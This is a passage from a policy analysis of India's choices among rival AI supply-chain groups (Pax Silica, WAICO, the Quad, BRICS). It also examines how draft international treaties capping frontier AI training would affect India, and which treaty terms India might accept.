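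Besides signing or refusing the treaty, India could have tested before the January 1967 deadline and joined in the upper tier. This would have been difficult because its plutonium plant opened only in the mid-1960s and Nehru had publicly opposed the bomb. India instead refused the treaty and waited until 1998 to build an open arsenal, so it faced the disadvantages of being outside for thirty years before it had the full benefit.

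No government has yet proposed a cut-off date for AI. If negotiators ever set one and let states keep the systems they have on that day, India's rank would depend far more on what it had built by then than on how well it argued. India would therefore have reason to build as much as it can beforehand and to resist any date that fixes the ranks permanently.

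## India between American-led, Chinese-led and Global South groups

India faced the nuclear suppliers largely alone, but it approaches AI as a member of many groups. In 2026 it joined the main American-led group on AI supply chains, stayed out of its Chinese-led counterpart, and hosted the summit of BRICS, which includes both China and Russia. These choices are better evidence of what India wants than its speeches, because joining one group can annoy members of another.

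### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI physically depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India and Brazil were not in the first group (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*).

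Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, explained the purpose at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He wants the United States to have the best technology, to make American-led systems "the global default", and to secure the supply chains behind them. He complained that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash". Indians who want sovereign AI make the same complaint, but since the cut-off of June 2026 they have directed it at Washington as well as Beijing. They also can't fully share Helberg's aim of making American-led systems the default, because India is one of the markets where that would happen.

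India joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition on 20 February 2026, at the end of India's AI summit. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the coalition "will define the 21st century economic and technological order", according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). India's foreign ministry described the benefits more modestly, as resilient supply chains, critical minerals, "trusted compute" and innovation, in a post covered by News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). ISAS judged that Washington wanted India for its engineers, data and market.

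India obtained one sentence on access in the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of advances shaping the AI economy. The stack is broad, since the signatories include "frontier foundation models" among the areas where they encourage partnership. But a government could endeavour to provide access and then decide against it without breaching the declaration. Indian officials tried to get a firmer commitment, and in June they brought home a spoken assurance.

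India also signed a bilateral addendum with the United States. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reported that the two governments rejected what they called the "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems. In June India signed a similar text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to Spanda AI Brief's *India Joins 34 Nations in Landmark AI Opportunity Statement* (2026). The signatories want light regulation and innovation in trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models". The mention of open models is useful to India, which would rely on them if a supplier cut it off, although American officials may not count Chinese open models as trusted.

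None of this binds India, but an Indian diplomat who proposed a universal ceiling would have to explain why India had promised Washington lighter regulation.

Pax Silica has produced few tangible results so far, as Jeffrey Bean concedes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He lists the usual criticisms (it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico) but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. He expects it to weaken if partners see no clear benefits, and he suspects that Washington also wants to keep them out of a "digital sovereignty trap". For India, the nearest practical project is a cargo verification system that starts in Panama and would reach India in its second phase.

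### What the San Francisco Declaration protects

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text at a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The fullest account is the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". A footnote to a later joint statement explains that in India the term means AI.

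The signatories commit themselves to protecting two kinds of asset:

- **Sensitive technologies**, meaning goods, software, materials, components, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge that AI supply chains need, where theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure**, meaning the ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms behind those supply chains, where disruption, hostile control or leaked data could cause serious harm.

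They also agreed on a common framework for identifying such assets, and agreed that national rules protecting those assets from "undue access, influence or control" need stronger enforcement. They proposed five working groups, on regulation, adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

The AI supply-chain declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology, no manufacturing contract and no list of forbidden suppliers, as Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) noted. Funding is uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had appropriated or how much had been spent.

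The signatories did not name China, but Chinese state media understood China to be the target. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

Such groups excluded India for most of its history as a nuclear power, but it has now agreed to help keep others out of one. India had already joined three export-control groups between 2016 and 2018, so the change is less abrupt than it looks, but those groups cover weapons and dual-use goods in general, while this one covers AI. If the working groups draw up a common list of sensitive technologies, India's partners will expect it to refuse some buyers, possibly including Russia, which still supplies many of India's weapons.

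India's signature suggests that it bargains over its place in technology tiers rather than objecting to them on principle, and that it can accept a restricted group if it is a member. But the signatories did not discuss who may train frontier AI, so India has not accepted a lower rank for itself.

### An absence at Kyoto

Six weeks before San Francisco, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. They promised researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing, and backed new ways of funding science, such as prizes and rapid grants. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) notes India's absence from the list but does not explain it.

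Australia, Israel and Qatar, which all signed with India at San Francisco, were also missing from the list, so it does not support reading India's absence as reluctance about an American project. The endorsements took place at an annual science forum in Japan, and the absences may simply reflect which ministers were there. India has no obvious objection to the contents either, since the New Delhi Declaration also deals with researchers' access to infrastructure.

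### The Quad

The Quad brings together the United States, India, Japan and Australia. Its foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 31 October and outlined more than $85 million in assistance to expand access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, according to *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026). The United States separately offered $10 million for recycling critical minerals in India and Southeast Asia. *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the ministers condemned economic coercion through export restrictions but avoided naming China.

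The Quad leaders then met in Manila on 17 November. In their *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), they affirmed a "Super Intelligence Accelerator" that would coordinate and fund AI access, deployment and technical help in the region. They also condemned cross-border terrorism, a phrase India favours because it uses it to refer to Pakistan.

The Quad gives India a role as a provider of AI to poorer neighbours, which suits its image, but the sums are small. At the prices Indian importers have been paying, $85 million would buy about 1,000 high-end GPUs for the whole region, equal to roughly 2 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's pool.

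The four leaders expressed "grave concerns" about arbitrary export restrictions, a phrase Indian officials could quote to Washington if the United States ever repeated the June order. But the leaders wrote nothing about limits on AI or who should negotiate them. Two days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. Although Modi had just met Trump as a partner, India had no part in those talks, which matter most for a tiered order.

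### WAICO and the cost of staying out

China's answer to these groups is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Beijing proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the signatories and reports that the UN secretary-general attended. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten African and 12 Asian countries signed, along with Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and others. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

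WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*, Beijing presents it as a place where developing countries can take part in work on standards, safety and technology sharing.

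India did not join China's global AI body. In August 2025, months before Pax Silica existed, unnamed Indian officials were already saying that India might endorse language welcoming the initiative without becoming a member. One promised a "calibrated" response, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. This timing suggests that India's American ties do not explain its decision.

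Nor does Pax Silica forbid its members to join. Kazakhstan belongs to both, since The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it among the American group's members. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the country had received an invitation from WAICO and would consider it alongside its other engagements. Four Asian countries have each made a different choice:

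| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Kyoto Vision | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | Signed | Absent | Stayed out |
| Singapore | Member | Signed | Endorsed | Invited |
| Kazakhstan | Member | Absent | Endorsed | Founder |
| Indonesia | Outside | Absent | Endorsed | Founder |

India's reasons probably have more to do with China. India refused to join China's Belt and Road programme, part of which runs through Kashmiri territory that India claims. But it joined the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and became its second-largest shareholder and largest borrower. The bank offered India money and a weighted vote. WAICO so far offers neither, and Pakistan is one of its founding members.

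*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian magazine The Week, argues that staying out is a mistake because China intends to lead in setting global AI norms, many of India's BRICS partners have joined, and those present at the start will shape rules that India later has to live with. It concludes that India's passive approach to alliances in technology governance puts it at risk of isolation, whatever its security concerns.

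The argument has some force, because early members usually write an organisation's procedures and fill its offices. But it depends on WAICO's rules mattering to non-members. The United States, Japan and South Korea have not joined, so the organisation cannot set terms for most of the world's frontier AI or for the chips it runs on.

India has more to lose by staying out of WAICO if Beijing makes it the channel for sharing technology. If China began to reserve its newest open-weight models, or help with running them, for WAICO members, India would lose access that no communiqué could replace.

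### BRICS, the G20 and the United Nations

India proposed more in the larger forums than in either of these groups, and mostly got general language in return.

In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the BRICS leaders set out a common position on AI that put the UN at the centre of global governance, defended each state's digital sovereignty and called for fairer access to the technology. Modi asked there for equal attention to risks and innovation, and for a shared repository of science and research for the Global South. India can use one principle in the leaders' text, a state's right to develop, to argue against a tiered order, because that right is hard to reconcile with a rule reserving frontier AI for other states. China and Russia also signed the text, which was easy for them because nobody was asking them to supply anything.

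India then took over the BRICS chair and hosted the next summit in 2026. Its position was harder by then because China and at least five other members (Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Iran) had signed WAICO's agreement in July. BRICS works by consensus, so India could keep the group from adopting WAICO as its own, but it could hardly turn BRICS into a rival platform. The Week described this as a test of India's standing among its partners. That is a fair test, because India has stayed out of a project that most of the large members support and has little to offer in return for their help on its own ideas.

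India has had more success in the G20. During its presidency in 2023, it persuaded the leaders to admit the African Union as a permanent member and to welcome its framework for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and instant payments). The leaders also agreed to pursue an approach to AI that favours innovation while taking account of risks. That wording matches India's own policy and imposes no restrictions.

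Modi first proposed his global compact on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The leaders had adopted their declaration the day before he spoke, and the United States did not attend. Three months later, the New Delhi Declaration also left out the compact, though India was the host. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and rejects global governance of AI, so the compact has little chance of being adopted there this year. India has not circulated a draft, which suggests that the compact is not a high priority.

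The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. It summarises evidence on civilian AI only and does not recommend policy. One member, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, also chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. The UN planned the first two meetings of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

These bodies suit India's usual approach because every state may attend, none has to accept a commitment, and no group of suppliers decides who is trusted. They are also the weakest places to settle who may build frontier AI. The panel could still matter if its scientists reported that models above some level of ability were dangerous regardless of where they were trained. A universal limit on ability would then have a basis that came from neither Washington nor Beijing.

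### Does India speak for the Global South?

India has worked hard to speak for developing countries. In 2023 and 2024 it held three online "Voice of Global South" summits for more than a hundred of them, without inviting China or Pakistan. It also brought the African Union into the G20 and hosted the first of the global AI summits to take place in a developing country.

On AI, however, developing countries have been readier to sign what China offers. At least 36 states signed WAICO's agreement within about two weeks, while India's charter on access to AI attracted only 25 endorsers. The comparison is imperfect, because the states that signed in Shanghai have not necessarily ratified the agreement, and the broader New Delhi Declaration drew far more endorsers than either. But South Africa and Nigeria, two of Africa's largest economies, have not endorsed even that declaration.

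China can offer things that India cannot, including strong open-weight models, its own hardware and loans. India's strengths are cheap digital services, models for languages that others neglect, and training. A government in East Africa may find these more useful than a frontier system, but they don't give India the authority to negotiate for other countries.

India's interests also differ from those of most developing countries, which want affordable access and have no plan to train a frontier model. A tiered order with a generous access guarantee might suit them. India wants access too, but it also wants a place near the top. In a negotiation, it could hold out for the right to build frontier models in the name of countries that would rather accept an offer of chips.

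### The case for India as a broker

Some supporters of Indian diplomacy would object that India gains from standing between groups and doesn't need to lead one. On this view, India can talk to Washington in the Quad and Pax Silica, to Beijing and Moscow in BRICS, and to poorer countries almost anywhere, and it can phrase each side's demands in terms the others will accept. In return it gets prestige, early knowledge of what others will concede, and offers from rivals who each want to keep it from moving closer to the other.

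The February summit is the best evidence that India can work with both China and the United States. India officially invited China to take part as a partner, for the first time according to Telecom Live's *For the first time, India invites China to its AI Summit*. China and the United States then both endorsed the summit's Declaration, a result few other hosts could have achieved.

It is unclear whether India brokered anything between the United States and China. It arrived at its wording by removing whatever they disagreed about, rather than by finding terms on which they could exchange things they wanted. The two countries now have their own dialogue on AI and have shown no wish to include a third party.

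India is not the only country that belongs to groups on both sides. The United Arab Emirates is a member of both BRICS and Pax Silica, and it has money to invest. Kazakhstan has gone further than India by joining both the American-led and Chinese-led AI groups. Because other countries can also act as intermediaries, India can't demand much in return for doing so.

Other objections concern India's conduct. Modi criticised secretive AI companies at the summit while his government was courting investment from the same industry. India therefore has a reason not to press its criticism, which the companies have reason to think is for show. Still, a government can properly take a company's money while disliking its business model, and India would be foolish to refuse Google's data centres.

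India's partners also want incompatible things. The United States wants American systems to be the default, China wants a leading role in setting the rules, and many smaller states want cheap technology from whoever will supply it. India can postpone choosing while the texts are voluntary. The San Francisco Declaration may force India to choose sooner than it would like, because a working group on technology security must eventually decide which buyers are unsafe, and these may include governments India claims to represent.

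The most serious difficulty for the thesis is that a member of a supply group that restricts technology cannot easily lead the countries it restricts. The public texts mention Indo-Pacific assistance and a customs project, but the only reported assurance of access was for India. India's defenders can answer that having one developing country inside the group, arguing for wider access, is better than having none. That would be persuasive if India had used its seat to win something for the others. Pax Silica is also a liability in some places where India seeks support. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in November against a technology hub planned under Pax Silica.

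### Would other states follow an Indian refusal?

Very few countries would probably follow India's lead. Singapore's government told parliament that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has no common position on either WAICO or Pax Silica, so even close neighbours are deciding separately. Countries signed up to WAICO in Shanghai without waiting for India, and others joined Pax Silica in its first weeks, before India did. The nuclear precedent also suggests that India would have few followers, since the twenty states that abstained with it in the 1968 vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty all eventually joined the treaty.

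The options open to India and other states depend largely on who proposes the order. If the United States proposed it, some states might refuse, but they would need another source of chips and models. China could supply these and India could not, so those states would be following Beijing. If Washington and Beijing proposed it together, a state that refused would have nowhere else to get frontier AI. India could endure that better than most because of its engineers and its existing stock of chips. Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia might join India in demanding better terms, which is much easier than staying out. An Indian refusal would therefore matter mainly because India would be withholding its own market and talent.

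That gives the leading states a reason to deal with India separately, and the United States may already have begun to do so. India missed the launch of Pax Silica but was among its "founders" eleven months later. Only ten of the group's members signed at San Francisco. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, belongs to Pax Silica but was not one of the ten, so the inner circle is not based on technical importance alone. Washington seems willing to give India a higher place than its position in the supply chain would justify.

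So far, though, this promotion has brought India more duties than rights. Real membership of an upper tier would mean a recognised right to train frontier models and a vote on the rules for everyone else. In an American-led order, Washington could grant India much of this through chip licences and joint projects, but a later president could withdraw it. In return, India would have to enforce restrictions on other countries, which would damage its claim to speak for them. In an order negotiated between Washington and Beijing, India would also need China's consent, and China still blocks its entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

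## Which terms India might accept

The Indian government has published no terms for joining a tiered AI order, so the terms it might accept have to be inferred from its record in other negotiations and from what it stands to gain or lose.

### Joining or holding out

A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Joining is worth

qA + T − L

to India, where A is the value of access to frontier AI, q is the chance that this access lasts, T is the value of transfers such as chips or shared computing, and L is the cost of a lower rank. Holding out is worth

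rA + pF − C

where r is the chance that India keeps its access anyway, p is the chance that it reaches the frontier by itself, F is the value of getting there, and C is the cost of trying.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are illustrative. Let A = 100, T = 10, L = 20, r = 0.6, p = 0.05, F = 300 and C = 20. Holding out is then worth 60 + 15 − 20 = 55, and joining is worth 100q − 10, so India joins only if q is above 0.65. Changing one number at a time moves this break-even point a long way.

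| Change | India joins if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Open-weight models raise r to 0.8 | 0.85 |
| A universal ceiling lowers L to 5 | 0.50 |
| Larger transfers raise T to 30 | 0.45 |
| Better prospects raise p to 0.15 | 0.95 |
| An embargo on outsiders lowers r to 0.3 | 0.35 |

Open-weight models raise r because India can run them without anyone's permission, so membership adds less. They would also reduce India's loss if it joined and its suppliers then broke their promise. Suppose an open-weight model were worth 70 whenever access failed, whether or not India had joined. The break-even point would then be about 0.77, which is still higher than without such models. A universal ceiling would lower the break-even point by reducing L, because India would accept the same limit as everyone else. L would still be above zero, since India would have to admit inspectors and give up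 some freedom.

The comparison also explains why the Indian debate is so hard to settle. Someone who puts p at 0.2 would refuse even a perfect guarantee, because holding out would be worth 100 and joining at most 90. *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026) argues that India's opportunity lies in making AI useful to real people rather than in winning the race to the most advanced model. On that view F is small, and India would have little reason to incur C. Even with the original numbers, a holdout does better by not racing, since it saves 20 and gives up an expected 15. India would keep the right to build frontier AI without exercising it, which is roughly its position today.

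The formula leaves out safety. If a treaty prevented a catastrophe, India would benefit whether or not it signed, unless its refusal caused the treaty to collapse. Fear of AI may therefore not be enough to persuade India to sign.

### How the draft treaties would treat India

No government has published a draft treaty on superintelligence, but researchers have. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The paper mentions India only as a state that acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT.

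The proposed treaty would ban every new training run above 10^24 FLOP in all member states. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors inside the data centre. These limits would affect Indian developers if India joined.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 2.3 × 10^23 | American and Chinese approval |
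| Sarvam-105B | 7.4 × 10^23 | American and Chinese approval |
| A trillion-parameter model like Moonshot's | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Banned if new, but the existing model could stay in use |

So the model that Sarvam hopes to finish by the end of January 2027 would probably be illegal, and each of its existing models would have needed Chinese approval. The Indian government seems very unlikely to let Chinese officials decide what an Indian company may train. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps on security grounds after a border clash killed twenty Indian soldiers in 2020.

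The same cap would affect countries differently. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025, and their draft lets owners keep running them under supervision. The leaders would therefore keep systems trained with hundreds of times more compute than India could ever use under the cap. This is in effect a cut-off date like the NPT's. India would still benefit, because the leaders would stop training bigger models and today's open-weight models would fall no further behind.

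Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, each with a veto. The council would settle disputes and could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other parties to the treaty could send it recommendations, which it could ignore. The council could add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", and India could claim to have significant power. The council's members would pay for the whole system, so India would save some money while it was not a member.

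Under the draft, India would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about the hardware needed to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model, in a declared facility within 120 days. India could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval, but buying the equipment to make them would require the council's consensus, which would give Beijing a veto over an Indian AI chip factory. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips, and India is planning its own GPU.

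Staying out would be worse. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and Scher and colleagues suggest that they could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities where they had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. If these penalties cut r to 0.2 and raised C to 60, holding out would be worth −25, and India would do better to join even if it expected to lose its access entirely. But the precedents in the draft are attacks on Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Members would be much more reluctant to bomb a data centre in India, which does have them, so an embargo and cyberattacks are the more realistic threats.

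In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with "much less but non-negligible" ability to develop frontier AI may stay outside. India fits that description well. Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because an outsider might catch up, and sets the notice period at four months, the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If India stayed outside, members would therefore have a reason to keep the right to withdraw. Finke also expects members to pressure outsiders to sign.

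An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. India rejected the NPT but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the contrast is evidence about the terms it accepts.

### One ceiling for everyone

A universal ceiling would offer the equal treatment that Indian diplomats have praised since the 1950s, but formal equality has not always been enough to win their support.

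| Treaty | Main rule | India's response |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Five states may keep nuclear weapons | Refused |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Every state phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Joined in 1992, after members had set up a fund for developing countries |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Every state destroys its chemical weapons | Joined, then declared its own stockpile and destroyed it by 2009 |
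| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | No state may test nuclear weapons | Refused |

India objected to the 1996 nuclear test ban, even though the treaty applied the same rule to everyone and Jawaharlal Nehru had called for an end to testing in 1954. By then, the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out around 2,000 tests and could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations, while India had tested once. India argued that the ban preserved their advantage and set no deadline for disarmament.

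Four treaties are a small sample, and security mattered far more in some than in others. But they suggest that India will sign a rule that applies equally to all countries if the leaders give up what they already have or pay for others to comply, and that it will refuse one that locks in the leaders' advantage. If so, India would probably accept Sundeep Waslekar's ceiling, which leaves it years of room to grow. It would probably reject the MIRI cap unless the leaders also retired their strongest models or shared them.

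The leaders' main objection would be that their rivals might cheat or refuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence shortly after a public appeal to prohibit it. But the paper uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a pause is against a state's self-interest. Schwab and colleagues cite a more basic doubt from the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that sees control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity.

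### An expiry date

India would give up less under a limit that ends on a fixed date, because it could still build frontier AI later. Finke recommends five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

India has some history of keeping limits it can leave, such as its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. But it would need to check whether other members could extend a limit past its expiry date. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An Indian negotiator would want the limit to lapse automatically unless every member, including India, agreed to renew it.

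The leaders could object that companies would stockpile chips and plans for a burst of training on the day the limit ended. Finke also sees this danger. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe, and they give their treaty no end date. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but only if it handed over or disabled its large clusters. India would lose most of the IndiaAI Mission's computing pool if it left.

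An expiry date also suits how AI agreements may come about. Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) predicts "repeated bargains over access, safety and public use" instead of a single settlement. India's position should improve with each round if its industry keeps growing, so India has good reason to avoid a permanent deal now.

### Promotion by published criteria

A treaty could let any state join the upper tier once it met published standards, instead of fixing a list of members. The standards might include a law on large training runs, an independent evaluator, protection against theft and a clean record on chip exports. Belfield's chip agreement would work similarly.

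India would welcome criteria that it expected to meet before its rivals. When it applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it asked members to judge each applicant on its record. China and Pakistan preferred common criteria for all states outside the NPT, which could have helped Pakistan join too. India's enthusiasm for published standards might therefore depend on what they required.

India would also have to strengthen its domestic oversight, because its AI guidelines are voluntary and its safety institute has no known power to stop a training run. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample likewise lacked the power to act on its findings.

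The leading states might worry that too many countries would qualify. They would have a stronger objection to criteria based on ability, such as having trained a model of a certain size, because these would reward states for joining the race the treaty was meant to slow. Criteria based on safety and security avoid this problem, and India could meet them sooner.

### Access with notice and arbitration

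Srinivasan writes that India doesn't need to win the model race but needs to be a country "that cannot be switched off". The oral assurance that S. Krishnan reported in June does not meet that standard. A stronger guarantee would cover future models as well as current ones, require written reasons and a notice period for any withdrawal, and let an independent panel rule on it.

India has negotiated similar terms before. Under its 2007 nuclear agreement with the United States, either side must give a year's written notice, with reasons, before ending the agreement. The United States also promised to help India build a fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to bring together other suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain. For AI, the equivalent of the fuel reserve would be a tested open-weight model, backed by a list of other suppliers.

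The nuclear agreement has no arbitration clause, and India's attitude to arbitration is mixed. In 2014 it accepted a tribunal's ruling that gave Bangladesh most of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal. But it ended dozens of investment treaties after foreign companies sued it under them. India would probably accept a panel that judged only the supplier's decisions and resist one that could also rule on Indian regulation.

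Washington would be very reluctant to let outsiders review a national security decision. Most tribunals would also be too slow, since the June cut-off ended before they would have appointed their members. A workable clause would let the supplier suspend a dangerous function immediately and give the panel a few days to rule. Scher and colleagues propose similarly short deadlines, giving an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, although the judges would be the United States and China.

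### Chip supply and shared computing

The term India would accept most easily is a treaty guarantee of a number of chips each year and a share of a joint computing centre. India has already joined Pax Silica and agreed to host an Emirati-funded supercomputer, a deal it formalised during Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2026, according to Joshi.

Joshi describes the Emirates' financial commitments in the United States as geopolitical insurance. India has less capital to invest, so it would have to offer its market, its engineers or help enforcing export rules.

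In the illustrative numbers, raising T by 20 has the same effect as removing the loss from a lower rank. In practice, more chips might be worth less than negotiators expect, since Indian users have not taken up all the computing that the IndiaAI Mission already offers. A share of a frontier-scale machine would be more valuable, because India has nothing like it and Indian engineers would learn from running it.

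The leaders would worry about chips being diverted, especially to Russia, and about India building up enough hardware to leave the treaty and race. They could address both concerns by delivering chips in yearly batches, but this would give them another way to cut India off.

### A vote in the governing body

India will probably insist on a vote if the body can change the rules after India joins. Under the MIRI draft, officials could lower the training limit with immediate effect for thirty days, and the two-member council could then make the change permanent. Selected states could join the council's debates but not vote. A similar arrangement affected India in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its export rules and India had no say.

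Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but the two are only slightly alike. The IAEA board has 35 members and reserves seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology in each region. India has held one of those seats since the agency began in 1957, although it never signed the NPT. An AI agency with the same rule would give India a seat as the most advanced AI country in South Asia, even without a frontier model.

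The leading states would say that a large board leaks secrets and moves too slowly to keep up with AI. They might agree to a compromise in which the board votes on limits and membership while a smaller group handles emergencies. India could accept that if emergency decisions expired within weeks.

### Inspections and the armed forces

India would almost certainly try to limit inspections to civil data centres that it had declared itself. It got a similar arrangement for its reactors before the 2008 waiver, and some of its AI computing may serve the armed forces. But it has accepted more intrusive checks under a treaty that applied the same rules to every member, when international inspectors verified the destruction of chemical weapons made by its defence research organisation.

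India's negotiators would have a weaker case for exempting military sites from inspection than they had over reactors. By 2006 India already had nuclear weapons, so inspecting its military reactors would not have kept it from getting them. A treaty on frontier AI would aim to prevent India from building something it does not yet have, and an uninspected military cluster would be the obvious place to build it. Engineers could also copy a finished model from a military site to a civil one in minutes.

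The MIRI draft offers a compromise for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access. Power and network measurements can give inspectors a good idea of whether a cluster is training a large model without showing them what data it holds. India might accept this if American and Chinese military sites had the same monitoring equipment.

A full military exemption would go further by freeing the armed forces from the training limit itself. India's votes against United Nations action on autonomous weapons suggest that it would want one. The United States and China would want one too, so they could object to India's only by giving up their own. If all three militaries were exempt, the treaty would limit only companies. A narrower exemption would let armed forces run and adapt existing models in secret but ban them from training new ones above the limit. That would protect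 most of what the Indian military can do today.

### Treatment no worse than China's

A parity clause would give India any right that China received, whether to train models, buy equipment or appoint inspectors. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave China a higher status than India, and an Indian government would find it hard to defend accepting a second treaty that did the same.

Parity with China matters mainly in a deal between Washington and Beijing. In an American-led order, India would probably get better treatment than China anyway, as it did under the abandoned chip rule of 2025. India has also received easier terms than China in a universal agreement. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol made China freeze its use of certain refrigerant gases from 2024 but gave India until 2028, because India was at an earlier stage of development.

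China could answer that it builds frontier AI and India doesn't, so equal rights would reward India for something it hasn't done. Pakistan would ask for parity with India. Washington might not mind the principle, but it would resist a clause that automatically gave India every concession it made to Beijing. India might settle for equality where voters would notice it most, such as a seat on the council and the right to send its own inspectors to Chinese sites.

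### What an Indian government could defend at home

The Indian cabinet can sign a treaty without a vote in parliament, but a binding limit on private companies' training runs would need legislation. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won only 240 of the 543 seats in the lower house in 2024 and has governed with allies since. One of them, the Telugu Desam Party, runs Andhra Pradesh, where Google is building its AI hub. That party would look closely at any treaty that might discourage data centres.

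Signing an international agreement can cause an Indian government serious trouble at home. Manmohan Singh's government lost its left-wing allies over the nuclear deal, and the BJP, then in opposition, also voted against the government. But the BJP kept the agreement after taking office in 2014. Indian parties often attack a deal as a surrender and then find it useful in government.

India can also withdraw very late in a negotiation. In 2019 it left the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement, after seven years of talks because farmers and manufacturers feared a surge in imports. Foreign negotiators should therefore not treat an agreed text as an Indian commitment.

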